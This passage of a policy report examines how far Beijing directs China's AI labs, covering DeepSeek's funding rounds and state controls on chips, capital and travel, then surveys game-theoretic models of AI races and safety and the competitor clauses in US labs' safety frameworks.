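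The passages on compute in the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translated into English by EUCLERA, come closest to describing a directed effort. The government promises to monitor and schedule computing power nationwide and to study the feasibility of "ultra-large-scale" clusters. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina collection that the scheduling is meant to send work to idle data centres. Local governments had rushed to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking that anyone needed them or that the grid could power them.

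This pools spare capacity for many users, whereas a crash programme to build the best model would put the best chips in one place and give them to one team. The large clusters might eventually serve that purpose, but the government is still studying whether to build them, so it is unlikely to have begun such a programme. The same passage also promises "market-oriented" construction and operation.

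The plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose technical approaches, partners and spending on state-funded projects. Ben Murphy of CSET thinks this is because too many of China's discoveries happen in state universities that are bad at turning them into products. The plan also calls for companies to take on more national research tasks, so the state does assign some work. Murphy warns that the plan has many aspirations but few specifics.

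### Who paid for DeepSeek

DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026. Its money came entirely from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). DeepSeek, the lab that made Chinese AI famous, was therefore not a state project when it built R1.

In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan, or $7 billion. Its founder, Liang, put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*), although people had expected the government's semiconductor fund to lead the round. Tencent contributed about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The national AI fund contributed 1 billion, or 2% of the total.

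The national fund invested a tenth as much as Tencent but got better terms. All the other outside investors had to put their money into an entity that Liang controls, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek listed earlier. The national fund was exempt from these conditions.

State investors played a much bigger part in the second round, which raised 105.5 billion yuan in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions had joined. According to a summary by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, they supplied 27% of the money. The national fund again put in 1 billion yuan, while China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and two state-backed financial firms each put in 2 to 8 billion.

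State investors have provided 19% of the money from DeepSeek's two rounds but own about 5% of the company. The second-round investors together hold 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to registration records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). If each investor's stake is proportional to its contribution, the state investors among them own 27% of that, or 4.7% of DeepSeek. The national fund's first investment adds about 0.2 percentage points.

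A 5% stake doesn't make the state central to DeepSeek, and some of these investors had commercial motives. CITIC Securities, for example, is helping DeepSeek prepare for a possible listing in Shanghai, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). Still, a rise from 2% to 27% of the money in four months is the largest recent move in the direction the first hypothesis predicts. Shareholdings may also understate official influence, because the government can stop a founder from leaving the country even without a seat on the board.

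DeepSeek doubled the size of the second funding round partly because of chip prices. During the fundraising, a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose in price in China from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. DeepSeek also wanted reserves in case an AI bubble burst. A state champion with an assured supply of chips would have had less reason to save up for them.

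State money matters more elsewhere in the industry. In early 2025, funds owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu within weeks of one another. These are guidance funds, or similar funds, which use public money to take stakes alongside private investors. Local officials often want a successful company in their own city, so even state money can increase the number of competitors. Banks are another channel. Triolo puts their loans to small and medium-sized technology companies at 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, though only part of that went to AI.

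### Newcomers, price cuts and listings

Tencent has put 20 billion yuan into DeepSeek over the two rounds while building its own Hy4 model. The food-delivery company Meituan, which makes a rival model called LongCat, invested in the second round. Neither hypothesis predicts this very well, but it looks more like companies hedging than labs carrying out assigned tasks.

Xiaomi and the games company miHoYo also came to model-building from other businesses, The Information noted. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gul, and by the end of June 2026 the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter. This probably pleased officials who want to replace Nvidia, but it seems unlikely that they chose Meituan, a food-delivery company, for the job.

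The leading Chinese companies released 16 new models in September 2026, or about one every two days, according to a Nikkei Asia count cited in *DeepSeek and Xiaomi Lead China’s AI Push With 16 New Models* (Ishtiaque, 2026). Many of these companies are building the same thing. MiniMax and ByteDance both released video generators on 31 July, and MiniMax advertised a price for high-resolution video that was less than a third of the price of mainstream models. Kuaishou and Shengshu also sell video generators, called Kling and Vidu, and a planner dividing up the work would probably not have asked for all four.

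Even state media give most of the credit to the companies. Liu (2026), in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*, quotes the academic Hu Qimu, who attributes the July releases to years of accumulated work. He says AI Plus has made the technology easier to use in practice.

Private investors have also been able to cash out, as the second hypothesis predicts. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by mid-June their market values were $95 billion and $17.7 billion. Both companies' shares later fell sharply, partly because early investors sold once their lock-up periods ended. Kuaishou has reportedly chosen banks for a Kling listing of more than $1 billion (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). In the same week, a former Tencent engineer was raising money for his own lab. Some companies have also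 left the frontier. 01.AI, once one of China's best-known AI start-ups, stopped training very large models in 2025.

### Where Beijing gives orders

Beijing has intervened most forcefully when companies, people or technology were about to leave China. Manus, a start-up founded in China, makes AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. In 2025 it took American investment, closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. Meta then bought it for more than $2 billion. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

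China's order came in April 2026, and by June Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). Moving the company's registration abroad had not protected the deal. But Beijing then left Manus's direction to its new investors instead of folding the company into a national project. In October, Manus raised more than $500 million and began reopening its Beijing office, with plans to concentrate on personal assistants.

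Three other Chinese companies, Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, will reportedly need government approval before they accept American investment, according to InternetUA's *Meta має намір розірвати угоду з Manus на 2 мільярди доларів* (2026).

Beijing has also restricted foreign travel by private-sector staff. Since early 2026, leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed approval to travel abroad. Bloomberg reported in September, according to InternetUA, that the spouses and children of some AI and chipmaking executives now need it too, even for short trips. Officials reportedly plan to extend the rule to more people. China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and managers of state companies, the South Korean outlet iNews24 noted, so the government is now treating some private employees as strategic assets.

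In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. Days later, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through apps and APIs without restriction, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The proposed controls apply to handing over the technology itself, so officials could gain a say over which weights Chinese labs publish.

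Beijing most clearly overrode the labs' wishes when it steered them away from Nvidia's H200s and towards Chinese chips. Without central direction, the labs would have bought as many H200s as Washington allowed. Beijing held back the input that Chinese labs most lack in order to help domestic chipmakers. A government whose priority was to have the best model as soon as possible would probably have let the labs buy the H200s.

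### Steering without running

Charles Sun of Yale, in DigiChina, takes a position between the two hypotheses. He argues that the state arranges incentives so that following national priorities is the cheapest choice, rather than telling companies which models to build or which chips to adopt. The Ministry of Finance has proposed treating domestic products as 20% cheaper when public bodies compare bids. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by as much as half. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the five-year plan was final, because compatibility had become a practical requirement for large public contracts.

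Sun's account is attractive partly because almost anything could be made to fit it. To be testable, it has to predict that companies will follow Beijing when that is profitable and go their own way when following would be expensive. Companies have mostly behaved this way. Zhipu gained customers by supporting Chinese chips. DeepSeek was still setting aside money to buy scarce Nvidia hardware at several times the foreign price. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed although official policy promotes open source, and it apparently suffered no penalty.

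Travel bans, the Manus order and the guidance on H200s are harder to describe as incentives. Sun is right about research and products, where companies still make most of the decisions, but he understates official control over chips, foreign capital and people. The first hypothesis is less accurate than Sun's view, because no lab has become the chosen champion, nobody has divided the work among the labs, and the state has not pooled the best chips for a single training run.

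The arrangement could also change quickly. Angela Huyue Zhang of the University of Southern California writes in DigiChina that Chinese regulators tend to leave a new industry alone until problems become obvious and then intervene abruptly, as they did in an earlier crackdown on internet companies. The Chinese government has so much power over its companies that it could start directing them within months if it decided the stakes were high enough.

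Beijing may also know less about its labs than outsiders assume. In September the internet regulator was reportedly investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Claude, something the government would presumably already know if it were running these labs.

### Is superintelligence the aim?

The new five-year plan is the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). The government says only that it will be "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in a sentence that also covers agents, robots and other technologies. The plan sets no date or budget for AGI and doesn't mention superintelligence.

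Part of the difficulty is translation. Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the DigiChina collection, points out that the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, literally means "general-purpose AI". It can suggest a tool with many uses, whereas American definitions of AGI usually involve matching human intelligence. Costigan notes that the Chinese government's 2026 annual work report didn't mention AGI. She concludes that Beijing considers AGI a worthwhile subject for researchers but has chosen not to stake the country's future on it.

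Some Chinese executives are much more ambitious. According to Jiang, Liang told prospective investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek wanted to do "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of its models and had no interest in anything else. He repeatedly said the goal was AGI. His stated goal is fairly credible, because investors usually want to hear about income, and Liang was telling them he didn't intend to chase it.

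Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said at the company's cloud computing conference in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and would be only the beginning. He said the ultimate aim was artificial superintelligence, which would improve itself and surpass people in every respect. Wu was speaking to customers of a business that rents out computing power, so he had the same reason as his American counterparts to make bold predictions about AI. But Alibaba also planned to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

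Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that only the American side has entered a race to superintelligence is better supported for the Chinese government than for Chinese companies. At least two leading Chinese labs say they want AGI or something beyond it, while the government's published plans are mostly about factories, phones and public services. Those plans can't rule out a secret programme, but the decision on H200s would be strange for a government that needed chips for one.

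### The same test for the United States

If a government plan makes China's AI industry a state project, the American industry could be called one too. Chorzempa finds "striking similarities" between the Chinese plan and the White House's AI Action Plan. Both governments treat AI as crucial to a contest between great powers, want to speed up its development and spread, and favour open models despite the risks. The White House wants "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance, while the Chinese plan uses military language about storming fortified positions.

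The US government also controls who may own and finance technology companies. Congress passed a law in 2024 to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The government restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies and, according to Peng, recently issued its first fine under those rules, over a deal involving AI for robots. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, twice the share that Chinese state investors appear to hold in DeepSeek, though Intel isn't an AI lab. The Pentagon has a more direct tie to AI companies through its deal to use their AI on its classified networks.

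The United States does not have a directed national effort, though a Chinese analyst could conclude from all this that it does. American labs raise their own money, buy their own chips and try to beat one another. The case for calling the Chinese effort directed is weak for much the same reason.

The two countries still differ in degree. Chorzempa thinks they differ most in the role of the state, since Washington mainly tries to remove obstacles while Beijing is building a domestic supply of chips, data and computing networks. The United States doesn't require the families of private AI executives to get permission before going on holiday. American executives can also oppose their government in public. Amodei has attacked Washington's policy on chip sales in essays and interviews, and Liang seems unlikely to do the same over Beijing's guidance on Nvidia chips.

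### What would settle the question

DeepSeek's planned listing could provide the best new evidence of how much control the state has over the company. A prospectus should show who holds the voting rights, how much the company receives in subsidies and how much of its income comes from public bodies. If the national AI fund has a veto over research or releases, its 1 billion yuan would matter far more than an investment of that size normally does.

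If the government builds the ultra-large computing clusters and rents them to anyone who can pay, they will be ordinary infrastructure. If it reserves the largest one for a single lab's training run, that will be the most important evidence for a national strategy. The registration system for open models could be just as revealing once officials reject an application. A refusal on security grounds would be consistent with a government that only controls what leaves the country, but an order to give the weights to a domestic rival would mean it had begun to manage the labs' work.

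A fall in the number of serious competitors would be ambiguous evidence that the government is directing the labs, because some will probably merge or give up when they run out of money or chips. Government orders to merge, or to stop training a model that had been assigned to another lab, would be much stronger evidence.

### Whom Washington could bargain with

If Beijing ran a directed effort, American negotiators could deal with one government and expect its labs to follow, but they would be asking that government to limit a project it had chosen and paid for. If Chinese AI development were fully decentralized, Beijing might sign a deal willingly and then struggle to enforce it. Dozens of companies would have their own reasons to cheat, and those furthest behind would have the most to gain. In that case, American labs might do better to approach their Chinese counterparts directly.

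It seems that nobody, including the US government, can now reach an agreement with Chinese labs without Beijing's consent, even though Beijing doesn't design the models. A Chinese executive may need permission just to attend a meeting abroad, and any agreement to share or withhold technology could fall under the new export rules.

Beijing would find it easier to keep a promise to block the release of dangerous models than a promise to limit what companies train inside their own data centres. It already registers AI services before companies offer them to the public, and it is extending its control over which technologies leave the country. It could use these powers to block a release fairly quickly. They would be much less useful for limiting training, because officials would need to know which chips each lab had, including smuggled ones, and what it was doing with them.

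Chinese negotiators have the same problem with the United States. The White House can't promise that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will observe a limit on training unless Congress gives it the power to impose one, which Congress had not done as of early December 2026.

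## What models of racing say about safety

Limits on AI development would matter less if competing labs voluntarily took enough care. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built mathematical models of dangerous races to work out when rivals would do so. The models leave out most of what happens in real companies and governments, so nobody can use them to predict the chance of a disaster. They are better for testing arguments, for example by working out what else must be true for a bigger American lead to make AI safer.

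### Racing to the precipice

Several later models build on the one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, developed at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The model uses four quantities:

- Capability, c, is how good a team is at building AI.
- Safety, s, is how much care a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
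- The lead, Δ (delta), is the difference in capability between the best team and the second best.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival's safe win, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's win is as bad as a disaster).

Care slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. Each team values winning safely at 1, a rival winning safely at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

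Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader chooses safety s. The follower is less capable by Δ, so it can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. That gives it an expected value of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e). The follower therefore gains by undercutting the leader when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

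The most safety a leader can choose without losing the race is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to compete is 0.25, and at that level the chance of disaster is 75%. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.05. That would give it an expected value of 0.05, the same as it gets from letting the leader win (0.25 × (1 − 0.8)). If the leader chose safety of 0.5, the follower could win with safety of 0.3, which would be worth three times as much to it as letting the leader win. Doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving enmity to 0.4 would raise the leader's maximum safety to 0.5.

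This shows how much care the leader can take without losing the race, but not that it will take that much. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) addresses this by adding luck to the model, so that the team with the higher score usually wins but not always. This version has only one stable pair of choices, and the leader's safety approaches Δ/e as the role of luck shrinks.

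### A longer lead, less hostility or more fear

The formula supports Amodei's argument that a lead gives developers time for safety. It equally supports the warning that talk of dominance makes AI more dangerous by increasing enmity. Some policies increase both the lead and enmity. If chip controls doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the level of safety the leader could maintain would stay at 0.5.

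Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams feel the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity affects the result, because the follower decides whether to take fewer precautions than the leader. While the United States leads, Beijing's fear of an American win makes it harder for American labs to be careful without losing their lead. American fear of a Chinese win would have this effect on Chinese labs only if China were ahead.

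A team's enmity also depends on how bad it thinks disaster would be. Enmity is the gap in value between winning and losing, divided by the gap between winning and disaster. If a team comes to think the second gap is twice as large as it had believed, its enmity halves, even if it likes its rival no better. People who want both countries to slow down could therefore make progress by convincing Beijing of the danger, without first making the two governments friendlier.

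*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explores this possibility by modeling two countries that must each pause or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause without having to trust each other. If they fear it somewhat less, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. If they fear it less still, both race. In a fourth outcome, the leader pauses but the laggard races, because it fears catastrophe too little to pass up a chance of overtaking. American opponents of a pause expect something like this. In the model, that outcome depends on how Beijing sees the risk, and Beijing's view could change.

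A longer lead may not make the race safer when the rival is very hostile. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard that is moderately hostile, or not very capable, won't use a risky technology until it has caught up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarising earlier work by Stafford's group, report that a larger gap increases the risk when hostility is high. A laggard has less reason to be careful if it expects to lose a careful race and hates the idea of losing.

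### Secrecy and the number of rivals

Armstrong and colleagues also compare races in which teams know different amounts about one another. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
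| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' can't tell whether cutting corners would help, so they do less of it. Adding teams usually increases the danger, partly because the runner-up is likely to be closer. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner of a large field is then probably a strong team that had little need to cut corners.

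*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a different approach and reaches a similar result about the number of companies. It divides a fixed pool of resources among companies and finds that a more fragmented industry spends more of the pool on speed and less on safety. Above a certain market size, companies in the model race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good.

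The finding on secrecy is less secure. Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that complete ignorance is at least as safe as each team knowing only its own strength. But they find that the risk is usually lower when teams also know each other's strength, unless a small advantage nearly guarantees victory. In their main example, this knowledge lowers the risk if a team that is 0.2 ahead in score has less than about a 77% chance of winning. The benefit of discovering that the rivals are far apart then outweighs the harm of discovering that they are close.

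They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by saying that his factories were turning them out like sausages. The United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, it learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to its own 40. American officials who overestimate China's AI could make the same mistake, and accurate measurements of China's lag would help prevent it.

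### When rivals would pace themselves

The teams in these models choose their level of safety once. Real labs can speed up, slow down and react to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two companies that can do the same. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is below the companies' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company's AI is at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits. Each company cares only about its profits, which grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

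A company that races adds capability 1 − g faster than one that keeps pace with safety research. If both companies race, each one's profits grow only (1 − g)(α − β) faster, because its rival's progress cancels some of the gain. The outcome depends on λ (lambda), the rate at which racing causes disaster.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing pays even when both do it, and the companies can't sustain joint pacing.
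- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing can last. Each company will do what it expects the other to do.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, a company with a small lead would rather slow down for a while even against a rival that never does. Pacing can last, but a permanent race can't.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The danger is 0.9, and both companies would be better off pacing together. But a leader that slows until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing, gets a value of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing throughout. This small loss is enough to make the leader race. Companies in this position need a reason to expect restraint from each other more than they need punishment.

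When the companies are tied and pacing, they race up to the safe level and then match the speed of safety research. If they have gone slightly past the safe level, they stop until safety research catches up. If they have gone far past it, they keep racing, because a long wait would slow their growth and still leave them exposed to the danger. An agreement that would have worked early might therefore fail later.

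If one company is ahead, it can stop until the other catches up, and then the two can set a shared pace. Amodei would find this hard to accept because the leading company would give up its whole lead.

Rivalry also has a different effect here than in the 2013 model. If each company's progress harms the other more (a larger β), joint racing becomes less profitable and the companies can sustain pacing at lower levels of danger, at least when the danger is constant. Two companies that mostly take customers from each other have more to gain from pacing than two that are each growing fast.

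### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Labs use new models internally before they release them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for six weeks. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay, L, before a company can see its rival's progress. If pacing means developing at a fraction g of full speed, a company that secretly races during the delay builds a lead of (1 − g)L. With pacing at half speed and models hidden for six months, that company gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress before anyone can react.

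When the danger is high, pacing can survive any delay. In the middle range it can survive only if the delay is short enough, and when the danger is low it can't survive however short the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators track models inside the labs, which is close to the first step Amodei proposed in September.

This is consistent with the finding that knowledge can be dangerous, because that finding, from Armstrong and colleagues, is about teams knowing how strong their rivals are. Fudenberg and Koh consider whether companies can see that a rival has broken a truce. An inspector could in principle confirm that a lab had kept to a speed limit without publishing how good its models were.

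More monitoring isn't always better, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can't restart after stopping and don't know at what level of capability disaster will occur. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point. If each finds out slowly, both may race until disaster. But when the companies only partly trust each other, finding out slightly faster can make the outcome worse, even though finding out much faster improves it, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

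### Putting numbers on a race between labs

The economist Li Gan quantifies these ideas in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper models three labs from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the largest share of the market, but a disaster at any lab ruins all of them.

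Gan asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the accumulated risk before a lab would accept it. For a lab in a race, the answer is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

- N is the number of labs, which is 3.
- r is the monthly rate at which labs discount future profits, 0.25%.
- κ (kappa) is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market, 0.075.
- π (pi) is the prize's share of the industry's value, one half.

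The first part, 0.75%, is three times the discount rate because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The second part, 7.5%, comes from the chance to take the prize from the other two labs. Together they come to about 8.3%. If one rule bound all three labs, none could get ahead and each would count the danger in full, so they would accept a month's delay if it cut the risk by more than 0.25%.

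| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

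The 75% is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18 months, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set κ so that three racing labs would choose to spend 50%. The model therefore shows how strong the pull would have to be for labs to race that fast under those conditions, but it can't show that commercial rivalry is what makes real labs hurry.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule still cuts it to about 4%. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the labs choose 50%. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%. Those surveys don't assume an 18-month sprint, but a reader who shares the researchers' view can't rely on these results.

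If one lab slows to 0.06%, its rivals cut their research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Gan stresses that this reduction is only 27% of what a common rule would achieve. It is still large, so the model gives little support to a lab's claim that slowing down alone would achieve nothing.

Labs respond to lower risk by racing faster, which offsets part of the benefit of extra safety work. When Gan raises the share of compute each lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the share devoted to capability research rises to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%.

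Complete openness would slow the labs as much as a common rule would. If every lab published each discovery immediately, none could get ahead, so none would have a reason to hurry. Releasing open weights from only some labs, after a delay, is far from complete openness.

### A leader and a follower who copies

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the same approach to two countries, one of which is six months behind and partly copies the other. If the leader stops, the follower soon has less to copy and has to rely on its own research. The time it takes to catch up is then

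lag × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the progress the follower makes by copying, divided by the progress it makes on its own. If copying contributes four times as much as its own work, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. If it copies nothing, it needs six. American labs could therefore pause for longer than the measured lag, but only if Chinese labs depend heavily on them. Gan doesn't show that they do. He takes the 12 months as given and works backwards to conclude that copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

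If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe somewhere is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, used for safety research, cuts it to 29%. A joint pause cuts it to 27% if it lasts 12 months and to 7% if it lasts 24. All these figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger for both, perhaps by using its AI to defend the world against the other's. The 7% figure depends mainly on that assumption, because the chance of catastrophe after the same pause is 79% if the follower keeps going and finishes with its weaker safety work.

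Some domestic rules backfire when a foreign rival is racing. A cap on monthly risk lowers the chance of a catastrophe caused by the leader from 75% to 65%, but raises the worldwide chance from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most at the end, when AI is most dangerous, and lets the less careful follower catch up. Using only 0.06% of compute for capability research suits three American labs with no foreign rival, but with one, it would let the follower overtake after about 14 months. Using a steady 5% for capability research and 25% for safety gives a worldwide chance of catastrophe of 41%.

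An agreement between the countries also becomes harder to keep over time. Both keep acquiring chips during a pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year and 5.7 months if it cheats after two. With Gan's illustrative values, the two countries would find the necessary monitoring worth its cost for about 19 months. Halving the cost extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. A cap on new data centres, such as the one Albert Wenger proposed, should slow this process because it limits the growth in compute.

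Being ahead gives the leader more time to react to cheating, but it gives the follower less reason to sign the agreement. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and doesn't need to copy, could catch up in 4.4 months. Near-equals would have less time to react, which gives some support to Anthropic's belief that talks are more likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. But if the leader also expects 55% of the control after an open race, instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and the agreement lasts only about 11 months.

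### How well the assumptions fit the United States and China

Most of these models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of a race between the two countries, lists this assumption among its limitations, since private companies and smaller states may be players too. The assumption affects how to apply the 2013 formula, in which Δ is the distance between the two best teams, because at present both are American. Δ would measure the gap with China only if a common rule made the American labs behave like a single team.

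The assumption that the winner takes everything makes sense for people who expect the first superintelligence to give its owner lasting control, but it doesn't fit the AI market, where customers switch models and a lab that falls behind can retake the lead a few months later. Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which companies earn profits continuously and the race has no finish line, fits that market better. Gan's model falls between the two, because a lab that finishes a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize only 55% of the time.

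In the 2013 model, only the winner's safety matters, but a trailing lab's AI can also do harm, as Kimi K3.1 Pro could with its hacking skills. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both sides take less care when the loser's safety also counts, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with the other.

Nobody can measure where safe AI ends, although the companies that pace themselves in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. *Racing to Ruin* drops that assumption but still has both companies agree on the odds of disaster. Rendall and colleagues describe even today's assessments of what AI can do as imprecise and often wrong, and estimates of its dangers vary far more. If Washington thought the danger was high and Beijing thought it was low, Washington would be ready to pace and Beijing would see no reason to, even though both faced the same risk.

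Chinese labs copy American ones. Armstrong and colleagues and Fudenberg and Koh leave copying out of their models, which therefore probably understate how much a pause by the leader would slow the follower. Gan includes copying in only one direction, so his model omits what a leader could learn from Chinese papers after a pause.

All the models assume that the follower wants to win. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China isn't trying to reach superintelligence first, Beijing may not mind an American win enough to cut corners on safety to prevent it. Its enmity in the formula would then be low, and American labs could be much more careful than they are now without losing to China.

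## How labs have treated safety under competitive pressure

In most of the formal models, a lab with a close and hostile rival takes less care. Real labs have been less consistent. The three leading US labs have all written policies that allow weaker safeguards if competitors don't match them. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both held up training in the second half of 2026, when Chinese models were only months behind. Competition with China is also hard to separate from competition among US labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are usually closer to one another than to any Chinese lab, so one that rushes a release may be reacting only to a US rival.

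### Policies that depend on what rivals do

A frontier safety policy lists dangerous abilities that a model might gain, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the precautions the lab will take if that happens. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A lab that takes these precautions when its competitors don't may lose customers to them.

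In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among the new framework's critics.

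These conditions would restrain OpenAI only a little. Once one dangerous system is available, almost any lab can argue that a second adds little to the overall risk, and being slightly safer than a careless rival is a low standard. The promise to announce any change is more useful because it gives outsiders a chance to object. In 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, though Axios reported in August that it would rewrite its safety rules.

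As part of its ordinary release decisions, Google DeepMind considers what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers have protected them, under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026). If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company says, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to anyone else.

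Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with two lists, one of precautions it plans to take whatever others do and one of stricter precautions it recommends to the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following" the stricter precautions "unilaterally". It argues that if careful labs paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it adds that this has not yet happened.

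The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains three promises about competitors. In these promises, a "highly capable" model is one that can replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
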